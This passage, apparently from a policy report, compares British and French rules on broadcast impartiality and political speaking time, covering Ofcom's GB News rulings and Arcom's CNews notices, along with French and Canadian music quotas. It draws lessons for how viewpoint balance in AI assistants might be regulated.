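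Once an issue counts as settled, however, broadcasters no longer have to balance it, even in programmes that reject the science. *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, which Channel 4 showed in 2007, argued that humans were not causing global warming. Ofcom decided that this question was settled, so the impartiality rules did not apply to the film's treatment of the science and did not require it to include the mainstream scientific view. It found a breach of those rules only in the part about policy towards developing countries.

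A separate duty of accuracy can fill this gap in news programmes. In August 2017 *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, interviewed Lord Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who campaigned against climate policies. He wrongly claimed that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. In April 2018 Ofcom found that the BBC had broken the rule on due accuracy, because the interviewer had not sufficiently challenged two incorrect statements. Ofcom did not object to Lawson's appearance. A viewpoint mandate for AI would also need an accuracy duty, since an answer could include every side and still get the facts wrong. Some governments already impose accuracy duties on AI systems.

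### Disputed figures in the 2016 referendum

False balance is harder to avoid when both sides are large and respectable. During the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Leave campaign said Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. The UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, called the figure misleading because it ignored the money Britain got back. The Treasury, which supported staying in, forecast that leaving would make households £4,300 a year worse off by 2030.

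Stephen Cushion and Justin Lewis of Cardiff University studied television news bulletins from the campaign and described a "statistical tit-for-tat", in which reporters tended to relay a number from one side and then one from the other. Reporters seldom used independent experts to tell viewers which number was better founded, so the coverage looked balanced but gave people little help in weighing the claims. The researchers studied only what broadcasters put out, so their work does not show how the coverage affected viewers' beliefs. It also cannot separate the effect of the impartiality rule from that of tight deadlines or reporters' reluctance to contradict senior politicians.

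The wording of Ofcom's guidance does give reporters a reason to be cautious, though. It tells broadcasters to put statistics in context, but also to take care before making unequivocal statements about contentious issues, and it gives statistical findings as an example. A reporter who calls one side's number wrong may have to defend that judgment to the regulator, so quoting both sides' numbers is safer. A company that had to answer for millions of chatbot replies would probably have the same incentive.

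### GB News and the politicians who present

GB News, which launched in 2021, has tested the Code more than any other large channel because it hires politicians as presenters. In March 2023 two Conservative MPs interviewed the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, on their weekly show, four days before his budget. Ofcom (2023) received 45 complaints and ruled in September that the programme had broken the impartiality rules.

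The most expensive case began on 12 February 2024, when GB News broadcast *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak. A general election was due within a year. Ofcom received more than 500 complaints. It did not object to the format, but it found that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform", a phrase quoted in RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). It also found that the audience's questions did not supply a wide enough range of significant views, and that the channel had not scheduled a clearly linked programme that would do so.

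GB News replied that the programme was meant to be the first of a series with party leaders. Ofcom announced an investigation a week after the broadcast, and the channel said Labour then put its participation on hold. If that is right, Ofcom's intervention helped prevent the balance it wanted. But Ofcom argued in its *Sanction decision GB News Ltd* that the programme carried such obvious risks that the channel should have taken further steps. The High Court agreed on 4 December 2026. Mrs Justice Collins Rice said, "There was no plan B," and the £100,000 fine stands. GB News is considering an appeal and plans to bring the format back in 2027.

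Under Ofcom's current guidance, if the other side declines an offer of airtime, the broadcaster must find another way to reflect the missing view, such as harder questions from the presenter, an objective summary, or quotations from the absent party's public statements. This is stricter than the standard in the Moldovan case, where the European Court of Human Rights thought that an offer to comment could have been enough. An AI assistant could easily comply, because it can summarise a politician's position without the politician accepting an invitation.

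The process was slow. Ofcom postponed its decision on a penalty because of the election (Stanley 2026, *A fine old mess*) and reached it only that October, three months after the vote. The court's ruling came almost 34 months after the broadcast.

Ofcom lost a separate High Court case to GB News. In *GB News Decisions Five Broadcast Standards Decisions* (March 2024), Ofcom found that politicians had acted as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes, which the Code allows only in exceptional cases. Two of the decisions concerned Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP. On one evening he read out a breaking story about a civil trial of Donald Trump, and on another he questioned a reporter in Nottingham about fatal stabbings. The shorter segment lasted 53 seconds, according to *GB News wins High Court challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows* (Glass, 2025).

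On 28 February 2025 Collins Rice, the same judge, quashed both decisions. Antoniou (2025), in *Ofcom clarifies rules on politicians presenting news*, explains her reasoning that the ban on politicians covers "news programmes", and that in law a programme cannot be both a news programme and a current affairs programme. A politician who reads the news during a current affairs show therefore falls outside the ban, though the item must still be accurate and duly impartial. BBC News, in *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*, reported that Ofcom had never lost such a case before. Ofcom withdrew the other three decisions within two weeks. The Media Leader's *Ofcom needs to truly prove its mettle this year* reported that Ofcom had abandoned 11 rulings and investigations, including some about the stations Talk and LBC.

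In *Politicians presenting news* (2025), Ofcom then proposed to stop politicians from presenting news in any kind of programme. Broadcasters objected. One response, quoted in Press Gazette, pointed out that football scores, the weather or a band's new tour could all count as news, so a politician could not mention them even when impartiality was not at risk. In October 2025 Ofcom left the rule unchanged but tightened the guidance. When a sitting politician presents news within another kind of programme, Ofcom will normally take their political status into account. The exception for news programmes now covers only events outside the station's control, such as a security lockdown that leaves a visiting MP as the only person in the studio. Stations that regularly use politicians must have a stand-in ready.

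Much therefore depends on whether a programme counts as news or current affairs. Ofcom treats short items, a newsreader and a running order as signs of news, and long discussions with guests as signs of current affairs. Stewart Purvis and Chris Banatvala, two former Ofcom executives, examined a week of GB News's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of that day. In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, Barnett (2026) uses their count to argue that the distinction is contrived. He also cites a report by the think tank Demos, which gathered evidence from 37 media regulators and found that, outside the UK, only those in Iceland and Malta reported serving politicians presenting news or current affairs.

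It is debatable whether this is gaming the rule. GB News followed the rule as a judge interpreted it, and its current affairs shows must still be duly impartial. But a viewer who hears about a stabbing from an MP probably doesn't ask whether the programme counts as news or current affairs. A rule that applied only when an AI assistant discusses "news" or "politics" would run into the same problem sooner, since one answer can mix news, explanation and advice.

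### Complaints and trust

The number of complaints is a poor guide to how well the rule works. Ofcom groups complaints into cases, each about one programme or issue, and then decides whether the case raises a substantive question under the Code. It found breaches in both the Hunt interview, which drew 45 complaints, and the Sunak programme, which drew more than 500. The Sunak programme probably drew more in large part because of its guest's fame.

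Ofcom defends the rule partly as a way of keeping public trust. In its guidance, it cites its 2023 survey of news consumption and reports that audiences trust the accuracy of broadcast news more than that of other sources. But the survey cannot show that the rule causes this trust, because television differs from newspapers and social media in many other ways. The BBC built its reputation long before Ofcom existed. The Code also requires accuracy, which may matter more to viewers than balance. People choose their sources, so those who distrust established broadcasters may have stopped watching.

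GB News and the BBC both work under the Code's impartiality rules, so if viewers trust one more than the other, the rules alone cannot explain the difference. The best evidence of the duty's effect would come from a period without it, as America had after 1987. Britain has had no such period, because commercial television has worked under an impartiality duty since it began in 1955. In 2020 the High Court rejected a challenge by the Russian channel RT and held that exempting even a single programme "would severely harm the quality of political discourse in this country". That prediction may be true, but nobody in Britain has been able to test it.

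### Professional norms or the regulator's choice

The case for a flexible standard is that newsrooms mostly enforce it themselves. Ofcom leaves the method to the broadcaster, so editors can decide whether a story needs an opposing guest, a tougher question or a second programme. Journalists trained under the standard apply it without waiting for a complaint. The duty also does not seem to have made broadcasters avoid politics. They covered the referendum heavily, and GB News fills its evenings with political argument.

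The decisions that Ofcom lists as examples in its guidance fit this account. GB News committed one of the 12 listed breaches of the rule on political controversy outside news, and the others involved channels with Russian or Iranian programming and small stations for religious or ethnic minority audiences. None involved the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5 or Sky. But large British broadcasters account for eight of the 23 listed breaches of the news rule, which covers accuracy as well as impartiality.

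But the lists would look the same if Ofcom were quicker to act against outsiders. And norms only help with broadcasters who share them. AI companies have no equivalent of the newsroom tradition, so a flexible duty on them would depend more on the regulator from the start.

When the norms don't settle a case, the outcome depends on what Ofcom decides to investigate. In February 2026 it declined to pursue a GB News interview, shown at midnight, in which Trump said London had "no-go areas" for police. The Anglo-Celt, in *Ofcom to investigate GB News over Donald Trump interview*, later reported that Ofcom was investigating a repeat shown 12 hours after the first broadcast. Ofcom can argue that the context differed, since a lunchtime audience may have different expectations. The New World, a magazine, linked the change of mind to its own reporting on the regulator, and GB News said it was "surprised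 and concerned" by the delay. Neither the channel nor its critics could have predicted the result from the text of the Code.

Critics on both sides accuse Ofcom of bias. Tettenborn (2025), in *Ofcom's vendetta against GB News has got to stop*, welcomed the court's ruling on Rees-Mogg as a victory over an overbearing regulator. Good Law Project (2026), in its *Pre-Action Letter*, threatened to sue Ofcom for refusing to investigate programmes about transgender people on Talk. Complaints from both sides do not prove that Ofcom has struck the right balance, because it could be too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others.

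Barnett's most telling example comes from Parliament in October 2026, when an MP suggested that Ofcom was too lenient with GB News and mentioned criticism from Purvis. Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, answered that he would encourage Purvis and the journalist Alan Rusbridger "to set up a left-wing version of GB News". That is a call for external pluralism, in which each channel leans its own way, but the law requires impartiality within each service. Barnett accepts some flexibility for stations such as LBC that are even-handed across their whole schedule, but thinks GB News falls far short of this. A regulator's enforcement can therefore change the kind of pluralism a country gets without any change to the statute.

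Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reported that the government was "exploring what action to take" over MPs who work as presenters on the channel, the most famous of whom is Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. There are respectable reasons for such a restriction, which most of Europe has, but Labour ministers would also be removing a rival party's leader from his presenting job. Ofcom's independence from ministers and the courts' willingness to overrule it give some protection, more than stations regulated by the FCC had when the Nixon White House was pressuring the networks by telephone. A fixed count would leave officials less to decide. France's regulator, which has had its own long dispute over the right-wing channel CNews, keeps a count of politicians' speaking time.

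## Counting speaking time in France

France regulates political balance on air largely by measuring speaking time. Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and digital media (the CSA until 2022), requires stations to record how long politicians speak and compares each party's total with its political weight in the country. This gives French editors a numerical target, whereas Britain's due impartiality rule lets editors decide how to comply.

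The count covers only politicians, but in 2024 a court told Arcom to consider everyone else who speaks as well. The two tests can give different results. Arcom found no significant breach in CNews's count for the first quarter of 2025, but it later found that the channel had clearly over-represented a single school of thought in March 2025.

### The rule outside elections

The duty rests on a 1986 law on freedom of communication. Until the end of 2017, the regulator compared the speaking time of the government's majority with that of the opposition. An official quoted in Tarbes7's *Le CSA change les règles du temps de parole des partis* called that system a "gasworks", a French expression for something overly complicated.

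Since January 2018, the president and the government have had a third of politicians' speaking time. The parties, including the governing one, share the other two-thirds by "equity", meaning in proportion to their weight. A party's weight depends on recent election results, the number and rank of its elected officials, the size of its parliamentary group, opinion polls, and its contribution to public debate. If a channel carries 90 hours of political speech in a quarter, the executive should have about 30 of them, and a party due 15% of the remaining 60 should have about nine.

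Someone has to decide what share of speaking time a party deserves, such as 15%. In *Hosting Media Bias*, a study of French television and radio, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can measure popularity or contribution to debate unambiguously, so stations keep considerable discretion. Thomas Bauder, the head of news at CNews, complains instead about the discretion of the regulator, Arcom. He said that under Arcom's interpretation, the radical-left party La France insoumise (LFI) can count for almost as much as the conservative Republicans.

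Bauder was testifying under oath in April 2025, along with executives from the three other free news channels, to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête concernant l’organisation des élections en France* (2025), a parliamentary inquiry into how France runs its elections. CNews logs the minutes by hand and sends Arcom a monthly report. In the first quarter of 2025, its competitor LCI carried about 80 hours of political speech from 40 parties, and BFMTV carried 230 hours. The rule allows both totals because it sets only the shares of speaking time, so a channel that found the counting burdensome could carry less politics.

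### Stricter rules at election time

The rules tighten as a vote approaches. Fabien Namias, who runs BFMTV, told the inquiry that a presidential campaign goes through a period of equity, then one of "reinforced equity", then one of exact equality of speaking time between the candidates. Stations count speaking time separately for four parts of the day, so they cannot give one candidate the evenings and another the hours after midnight.

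Namias called these rules too strict. He said BFMTV had regularly found in recent elections, including the most important ones, that they could discourage coverage, and he gave local elections as an example. Strict equality can have this effect because a station that interviews one of twelve candidates for half an hour must then give the other eleven five and a half hours in total. American stations face the same problem under the equal time rule.

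Namias speaks for a company that would like lighter rules, and he gave no figures. Arcom was more positive after a municipal campaign, reporting that broadcasters had generally respected equity. But Arcom was judging the coverage that aired, and its warmest praise went to local stations, for their work in a large number of towns, and to the local networks of public broadcasters. A national news channel could have skipped most of the campaign without changing that assessment. A proper test of the claim would compare how much election coverage each channel carries just before and just after strict equality begins.

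Stations can also follow the rules while giving rival candidates very different audiences. Claire Sécail, a media historian at the French national research centre CNRS, told an earlier inquiry, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur l’attribution, le contenu et le contrôle des autorisations* (2024), that one of the four parts of the day runs from 6 p.m. to midnight. Audiences vary enormously over those six hours, yet a station can balance a candidate at 8 p.m. with a rival at 11.30 p.m. Sécail had studied C8, an entertainment channel in the same group as CNews, and said it used technical features of the rules to favour certain candidates, even during the period of strict equality. She wanted Arcom to base the time slots on audience data, which it could do without a new law.

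During elections, Arcom can also act on commentary, under rules that require stations to present the campaign with moderation and honesty. On 27 June 2024, three days before the first round of a snap parliamentary election, it gave the radio station Europe 1 a formal notice for one-sided coverage. A formal notice is an order to comply that carries no penalty itself but allows Arcom to punish a repeat breach. Europe 1 challenged the notice in court and lost (Blocman, 2025, *Confirmation of Arcom's formal notice to Europe 1*).

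### Commentators in place of politicians

Éric Zemmour was a regular far-right commentator on CNews before he ran for president in 2022. The economist Julia Cagé told the same 2024 inquiry that Arcom did not count his speaking time there until September 2021. The rules had not covered him because he held no office and represented no party. Cagé argued that CNews had filled much of its schedule in this way, with debates between columnists and "specialists" where another channel might have invited politicians. She cited a remark by Roch-Olivier Maistre, then Arcom's president, that CNews strictly respected political pluralism while coming close to being an opinion channel. She thought both could be true because of what Arcom chose to measure.

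Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022) measured the gap in an earlier version of *Hosting Media Bias*. They used the records of the national broadcasting archive, whose staff note the hosts and guests of each programme by hand, and covered 6.3 million programmes on 14 television channels and 8 radio stations between 2002 and 2020. They identified politicians from election results and government posts, and other guests with a visible political commitment from the speaker lists of parties' summer meetings, the contributors to partisan think tanks, and published endorsements of candidates. Agnès Verdier-Molinié, for instance, runs a free-market think tank and holds no office, so Arcom does not count her time.

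If only politicians are counted, as in the official kind of measure, CNews and its predecessor i-Télé gave the radical right 1.81 percentage points more speaking time over the whole period than France 2, the main public channel, did. That is slightly less than BFMTV's 1.87. Adding politically committed guests raises the figure for CNews to 5.03 points, while the next channel, LCI, reaches only 2.09.

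These averages include many years before the channel changed character. In 2015 the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of the Canal+ group, which owned i-Télé, C8 and Canal+. The economists compared the change on those channels with the change on other stations, after checking that the two groups had followed parallel trends before the takeover. By the 2019–20 season, the takeover had raised the radical right's share on CNews by nearly 15 percentage points, from 7.4% in 2013–14.

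In their 2024 version, Cagé and colleagues narrowed the sample to 2.1 million programmes and estimated the effect across all of Bolloré's channels at 5.53 points. The rise is larger when uncounted guests are included, which suggests the channels used them to get round the rules. But the rise is also significant for politicians alone, so counting didn't prevent a rise even in the speech that was counted, perhaps because equity gives stations so much discretion.

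Across all stations, the share of political guests' time that went to politically committed non-politicians rose from about 7% at the start of the period to more than 15% at the end. Some of this rise would have happened without any rule to avoid, because talk shows are cheap to make and their share of airtime nearly doubled between 2009 and 2021. The method is also rough in places. The economists divide a programme's length equally among its guests, although a check against face recognition showed that this explains 87% of the variation in screen time. They measure only guests, so they miss what presenters say, which mattered a great deal on CNews.

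In 2022 the economists thought a programme's host was a better guide to its politics than its owner. The latest version of their paper, *Political Bias in the Media* (2025), attributes three-quarters of the differences in political coverage to decisions by the outlet and only a minor role to journalists' own preferences. After the takeover many journalists left, and those who stayed largely adapted, at almost no extra cost in salaries. This weakens the hope, which has some basis in Britain, that newsroom norms will do the regulator's work, since they did little of it here once the owner wanted something else.

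Arcom has tried to close the gap by counting more people. Quentin Bataillon, who chaired the 2024 inquiry, said that Arcom now identifies speakers who take money from political organisations and tells channels to count their time towards the party concerned. CNews received such a list. The people on it disputed the link, and most of them are no longer invited. The channel may have been using them to evade the rule and dropped them when that stopped working. But the episode also looks like a chilling effect, since commentators lost their place on air once their speaking time counted towards a party's total.

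An AI assistant is more like Zemmour than like a party spokesman, because it holds no office and speaks for no party. Any slant is likely to be in its own explanations. A rule that checked whether an assistant had reported each party's position would miss this slant, just as Arcom's count missed Zemmour.

### Required airtime after midnight

Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of LFI, refuses to appear on CNews. The channel must still give his party its share of speaking time, so it broadcasts his speeches. In 2025 Antoine Léaument, an LFI deputy and the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether showing a Mélenchon rally at five or six in the morning was a way of respecting pluralism.

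Bauder replied that the channel kept to the rules, which allow up to 25% of politicians' speaking time to fall between midnight and 6 a.m. He said it had gone too far in one quarter, but had corrected this after the regulator wrote to it in 2021, and that it also showed Mélenchon's speeches in the daytime. The boycott makes balance harder, since a station cannot force a politician into the studio, but it did not require the channel to use a 5 a.m. slot. Ofcom asks British broadcasters to find a substitute when a politician refuses to appear.

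Public radio did much the same to a party on the other side. In June 2026 Arcom gave Radio France a formal notice after concluding that France Inter and France Info had under-represented the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's radical-right party, in the daytime. In the first quarter of the year, nearly 60% of the party's speaking time on France Inter aired between midnight and 5.59 a.m. On the news station France Info, the share was more than 70%, according to Electron Libre, a French media-industry site.

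Philippe Ballard, a National Rally deputy, adds in a written question to the government, *Respect du pluralisme sur les antennes de l'audiovisuel public*, that his party had only about 9% of political speech on each station. He writes that Arcom had already alerted Radio France over the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Radio France's managers blamed a technical error. The European Conservative's *French State Radio Gives RN a Voice* rejects that explanation as bad faith. The magazine is hostile to Radio France, but the two earlier warnings do make a technical error harder to believe.

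Minutes are a poor measure of a party's access to the public because they don't account for audience size. Suppose 500,000 people watch a channel at 8 p.m. and 20,000 at 4 a.m. If two parties get equal time, one in each slot, the first reaches 25 times as many people. Audience avoidance hardly arises when a station schedules the required content at 4 a.m., because few people are watching. An assistant could similarly put the opposing view at the bottom of a long answer or behind a link that few users open.

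Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation, made a similar charge against CNews in November 2025, using its own figures for how the channel divided politicians' time. Arcom rejected RSF's conclusions. France 2 then edited a documentary about CNews to remove a segment based on the figures, according to Particle.news' *Arcom Rebukes France 2’s ‘Complément d’Enquête’ as Parliament Probes Public Media Neutrality*. France 2's journalists protested at the timing of Arcom's rejection, saying that the regulator had received the study days earlier and had declined to give interviews.

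Arcom later rejected a complaint that the documentary had breached the duty of honest reporting. But it said in *The programme ‘Complément d’enquête’, shown on 27 November 2025* (2026) that viewers should have been told RSF's speaking-time figures were disputed. Both sides may have been partly right about CNews. Because the rule allows a quarter of political speech to air at night, a channel can satisfy Arcom and still keep one party mostly out of the hours when people are watching.

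### Speakers counted for a party they hardly represent

Julien Dray, a former Socialist deputy, appears on CNews two or three times a week on average. The channel counts his time as the Socialist Party's, according to *Carton rouge* (Sleeping Giants France, 2026). The group, which campaigns against Bolloré's media, relies on an investigation by the news site Mediapart. Dray said in December 2024 that he wanted to rejoin the party, but apparently never did.

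If that is right, each of Dray's appearances uses up time that the party's actual leaders might have had. The group also complains about how he uses the time. In a discussion of immigration and violence in June 2025, he agreed that migration was "incontestably" part of the problem and added that stopping it would not end the violence already happening. He disagreed to some extent, but a current Socialist spokesman would probably have disagreed more strongly.

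Arcom's count misses what the FCC's count missed in the motorcycle helmet case, and another problem is that someone must first assign each speaker to a party.

No method of assigning speakers to parties works in every case. Counting only party members would leave out Dray, whose background is plainly on the left. Requiring the party's consent would let leaders disown their dissidents. Going by what speakers say would mean classifying their opinions. Namias said that former politicians are still counted under their old party for a period that Arcom decides, and that BFMTV usually talks to the party before hiring one as a commentator, so that the party does not lose airtime as a result. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on the channel's goodwill.

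Bauder gave the harder example of Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister who comments on LCI. His political label depends on who else is in the studio. Most viewers would place him to the right of the Green politician Daniel Cohn-Bendit, but he would look left-wing next to Patrick Buisson, a hard-right adviser to former president Nicolas Sarkozy.

Guillaume Debré, who runs LCI, said that left and right are of little use for foreign affairs. His channel has devised its own categories, such as sovereigntists, protectionists, human-rights advocates and realists, and tries to put a realist opposite a human-rights advocate. Anyone counting the views in an AI assistant's answers would need a similar list, and the choice of categories would determine much of the result.

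### From politicians to everyone on air

The wider test began in November 2021, when RSF asked the regulator to act against CNews for a lack of diverse viewpoints. Arcom refused, saying it only had to look at politicians' airtime. RSF challenged the refusal before the Conseil d’État, France's highest administrative court.

On 13 February 2024 the court ruled that Arcom must take account of everyone who takes part in a station's programmes, including presenters, commentators and guests. It left the method to Arcom and gave it six months to reconsider. The court did not decide whether CNews had broken the law. It also rejected RSF's argument that CNews broadcast too many debates to count as a news service.

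Under a resolution adopted on 17 July 2024, Arcom checks for a "manifest and lasting imbalance" in the expression of schools of thought. It considers the variety of subjects, the diversity of speakers, and whether different viewpoints are expressed when a subject comes up. The assessment must cover at least one month for rolling news channels and at least three months for other stations (Arcom, *Délibération n° 2024-15 du 17 juillet 2024*, 2024). Broadcasters must supply the evidence Arcom requests.

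A week later, it applied the test to CNews programmes that had aired more than three years earlier, in May 2021. It decided that the channel had covered subjects such as violence against the police and the effects of immigration one-sidedly, and issued a warning, a step below a formal notice.

Four other organisations then asked Arcom to make nine television channels and five radio stations change their line-ups, so that each current of thought had speaking time in proportion to its weight in French society. This would have extended the formula used for politicians to opinions in general. The court rejected the request in July 2025, as the Conseil d'État's *Pluralism in television and radio* explains. Arcom must judge diversity as a whole, without classifying individual speakers by their opinions.

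The court had a good reason not to require proportional speaking time, since that would have needed an official register of what every commentator believes. But this means Arcom can count speaking time only for politicians. For everyone else, it has to form an impression of a month's output and then defend it.

### What Arcom did with 168 hours of CNews

RSF complained again on 15 January 2026, this time about CNews's programmes in March 2025. Arcom upheld the complaint and described its method in the *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice*.

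Arcom's staff watched 168 hours of news programmes, roughly 30% of what CNews broadcasts live in a month. They chose the programmes with the largest audiences, and the sample accounted for more than half of the channel's total viewing in March 2025, according to Arcom's press release *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026). This is better than sampling hours at random, because a dissenting guest at 4 a.m. then cannot offset the evening's most popular programme.

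They then split each programme into segments by topic, using the news industry's standard subject categories. Politics came up 263 times and crime and justice 243 times, together about half of all occurrences. They also grouped the segments into narrower themes, dominated by security, the war in Ukraine, LFI, relations between France and Algeria, and political life. For each segment they recorded what the speakers said and whether anybody contradicted them.

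In more than three-quarters of the segments on each of the five themes, the panel broadly agreed, or the one person who disagreed was isolated and sometimes brushed aside. The same opinions recurred across segments. On security, speakers repeatedly linked crime to immigration, and nobody offered another explanation. On Ukraine, they criticised French aid, arguing that domestic security mattered more.

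Arcom also examined how the debates were run. Several popular programmes open with an editorial by the presenter, and the panel often echoed it, as did some later programmes the same day. Presenters cut short guests who disagreed. Regular commentators, who gave opinions on every subject, often had a larger role than guests who knew the subject. A count of minutes would not record any of this, or the on-screen captions that Léaument had objected to in 2025, including one on whether Nazism had passed to the far left.

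CNews defended itself with a long list of transcripts in which guests had disagreed, and with an automated tally showing more than 550 distinct "ideas/opinions" about the war in Ukraine in a single month. Arcom answered that the channel had not substantiated the tally, and that scattered examples did not show other views appearing often enough to offset the dominant one. I think Arcom was right about the tally

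An automated count of that kind would rate 550 variations on one position as highly diverse. Measuring an AI assistant's balance by counting its arguments could have the same flaw.

*Pluralism in the expression of different schools of thought* (Blocman, 2026) sets out the limits of the notice. A channel may have an editorial line, give some topics more time than others, and fill its schedule with debates. No single programme has to be balanced. Arcom forbids a structural imbalance that leaves one school of thought plainly over-represented across the whole schedule. This duty is lighter than Ofcom's and looks more like an enforced version of the fairness doctrine.

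The notice came 15 months after the broadcasts. RSF waited about ten months, until January 2026, to file, and Arcom then took five months to investigate and decide, which is quick for work on this scale. Arcom can act during a campaign when the material is narrower, as the Europe 1 notice shows. But a test that needs at least a month of programmes, plus the channel's reply, will produce its findings after viewers have moved on.

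### Judging ideas

The objection to this is that officials have stopped measuring access and started evaluating opinions. *Pluralism of Opinions* (Szczepanski, 2026) traces the change. The regulator used to track politicians' airtime without considering what they said. A Conseil d'État ruling in January 2023 made it consider the conditions in which the airtime was broadcast, which led to cases such as Radio France's. The 2024 ruling then added the opinions of everyone on air.

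Sophie Blanc, another National Rally deputy, makes the legal version of the argument in a question to the government, *Critères retenus par l'Autorité de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle*. She writes that broadcasters cannot tell in advance how much imbalance will bring a formal notice, so cautious editors will censor themselves. She asks whether Arcom should publish its sampling methods and criteria in detail. Her party gains from CNews's coverage, but her request is fair.

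Arcom replies that it disqualifies no opinion and only asks for others to appear beside it. This has some merit, because an official can find that nobody on a panel disagreed without deciding whether the panel was right. But the official still has to describe the dominant opinion and know which other views are "present in the public debate". Arcom's description includes the supposed threat of immigration and Islam, distrust of judges and systematic criticism of LFI. People who hold those views will read it as a government body characterizing their politics.

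The lack of a benchmark seems to me a bigger weakness than the intrusion. Arcom found "more than three-quarters" on CNews, but its decision does not indicate whether 60% would have been acceptable, or include comparable figures for BFMTV, LCI or franceinfo. Panellists on those channels may also often agree with one another, for instance on Ukraine. CNews's segments are probably more uniform than its rivals', given what Cagé and colleagues found about its guests, but nobody can say by how much without the other channels' figures.

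Martin Ajdari, Arcom's president since 2025, told the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur la neutralité, le fonctionnement et le financement* (2026), an inquiry into public broadcasting, that Arcom generally acts on complaints. He said it cannot watch tens of thousands of hours of programmes, and critics would accuse it of choosing its victims if it picked its own cases. Between 2023 and 2025, Arcom received 140,000 complaints about professional standards, which concerned only 900 broadcast sequences. It intervened with the broadcaster in 20% of cases.

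This arrangement leaves the choice to whoever complains. Brussels Signal's *Conservative news channel CNews targeted by Arcom again* (2026) accuses RSF of pursuing Bolloré's channels while neglecting public broadcasters, and notes that RSF gets more than half of its budget from public bodies. The outlet is partisan, and the Radio France notice shows that Arcom does act against public stations. But the American history of organised complaints is some reason to take the worry seriously.

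Arcom has partly accepted the point. Alongside the CNews notice, it announced that it would monitor all four national news channels under the wider test before the coming elections, in addition to the usual count. This should produce the missing comparison. It also means that Arcom, which had avoided choosing which channels to monitor, will now monitor a fixed group.

CNews has received no penalty so far. In the month that Arcom examined, it was France's most-watched news channel, with 3.2% of the television audience. A fine or other sanction would require a new breach and an independent investigator's report. If a new case took as long as the last one, a ruling on programmes from September 2026 would come in December 2027, several months after the presidential election.

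## Music quotas on French and Canadian radio

Arcom monitors the songs that stations play as well as the airtime they give politicians. French law requires private radio stations to devote a fixed share of their music to songs in French, and Canadian law requires a fixed share of Canadian songs. Regulators can enforce these output quotas without deciding whether an opinion is reasonable.

### The required shares

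The French parliament imposed its quota in 1994, when some stations were playing as little as 5% French-language music, according to *Mission «flash» sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* (Provendier and Victory, 2019), a review by two deputies. The standard rule requires 40% of songs to be in French or a regional language of France, and half of those to come from new talent or new releases. A song counts as French if more than half of its sung part is in French.

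Under the *Revised Commercial Radio Policy* (2022) of the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, a song normally counts as Canadian if it earns at least two of four points, known as MAPL for music, artist, performance and lyrics. The points are for music composed entirely by a Canadian, a Canadian main performer, a recording made wholly in Canada, and lyrics written entirely by a Canadian. French-language stations in Canada must also meet a quota for songs in French.

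| Type of station | Minimum share | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| France, standard | 40% in French | half from new talent or new releases |
| France, young talent (NRJ, Skyrock) | 35% in French | new French-language talent at least 25% of all songs |
| France, older songs (Nostalgie) | 60% in French | new releases at most 10% |
| France, music discovery (Radio Nova) | 15% in French | all from new talent or new releases |
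| Canada, commercial | 35% Canadian | 35% on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. too |
| Canada, French-language commercial | 65% in French, on top of the Canadian quota | 55% on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. |

The Canadian figures apply to popular music. The CRTC's *Canadian content requirements for music on Canadian radio* lists lower figures for jazz, classical music and oldies, where stations have fewer Canadian recordings to choose from.

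The company Yacast checks the French quotas for the regulator, Arcom, by logging what stations play. CNM's *La radio en 2024* (2025), a methods note from France's national music centre, describes teams of operators who listen to each song and assign it a language. Arcom calculates each station's share monthly and judges the station on its quarterly average. About 1,000 stations have such obligations, and Provendier and Victory concede that the regulator can hardly check them all.

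Canadian stations have had to work out for themselves which songs qualify as Canadian, using several industry sources. The CRTC was already building a public database in December 2022 and launched it in October 2026 (CRTC, 2026). The first version covers a large selection of popular Canadian songs, and the regulator will keep adding to it (Blake, 2026).

Few of the stations the CRTC assessed in the three years before its 2022 policy had broken the popular-music quota. Global News' *This is long overdue* (2026) calls the quota the most important requirement for keeping a radio licence. In August 2026, however, the CRTC renewed many radio licences for indefinite terms (CRTC, 2026). Those stations must still meet the quota, but they no longer face a compliance review on a fixed date.

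### Sixty songs before breakfast

At first, some stations in both countries played the required songs when few people were listening, as French stations have done with politicians they would rather not air. Provendier and Victory report that some French stations broadcast sixty French-language songs in one block early in the morning. The Wikipedia article *Canadian content* describes FM stations that packed Canadian songs into blocks in the early morning or after midnight.

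Both regulators responded by setting hours in which stations must meet the quotas. The French quota now applies from 6 a.m. to 10.30 p.m. on weekdays, with a slightly later start at weekends. A song counts only if the station plays at least two minutes of it, or all of it if it is shorter.

The hours over which a quota is measured affect how many people hear the required songs. The CRTC refused a request from Canadian broadcasters to extend the weekday period by an hour at each end, so that it ran from 5 a.m. to 7 p.m. Although it covered more hours, the longer period would have let stations play more of their Canadian songs when fewer people were listening and still meet the average. Listening roughly doubles between the hour before 6 a.m. and the hour after it.

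Canadian rules still let French-language stations play a smaller share of French music during weekday daytime, which the rules treat as peak hours. Stations must play 65% of their music in French over the week, but only 55% during weekday daytime, which makes up 60 of the 126 hours in the broadcasting week. A station that spreads its music evenly and plays exactly 55% in the daytime therefore has to play about 74% in French in the evenings and at weekends.

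### Ten hits and a cap

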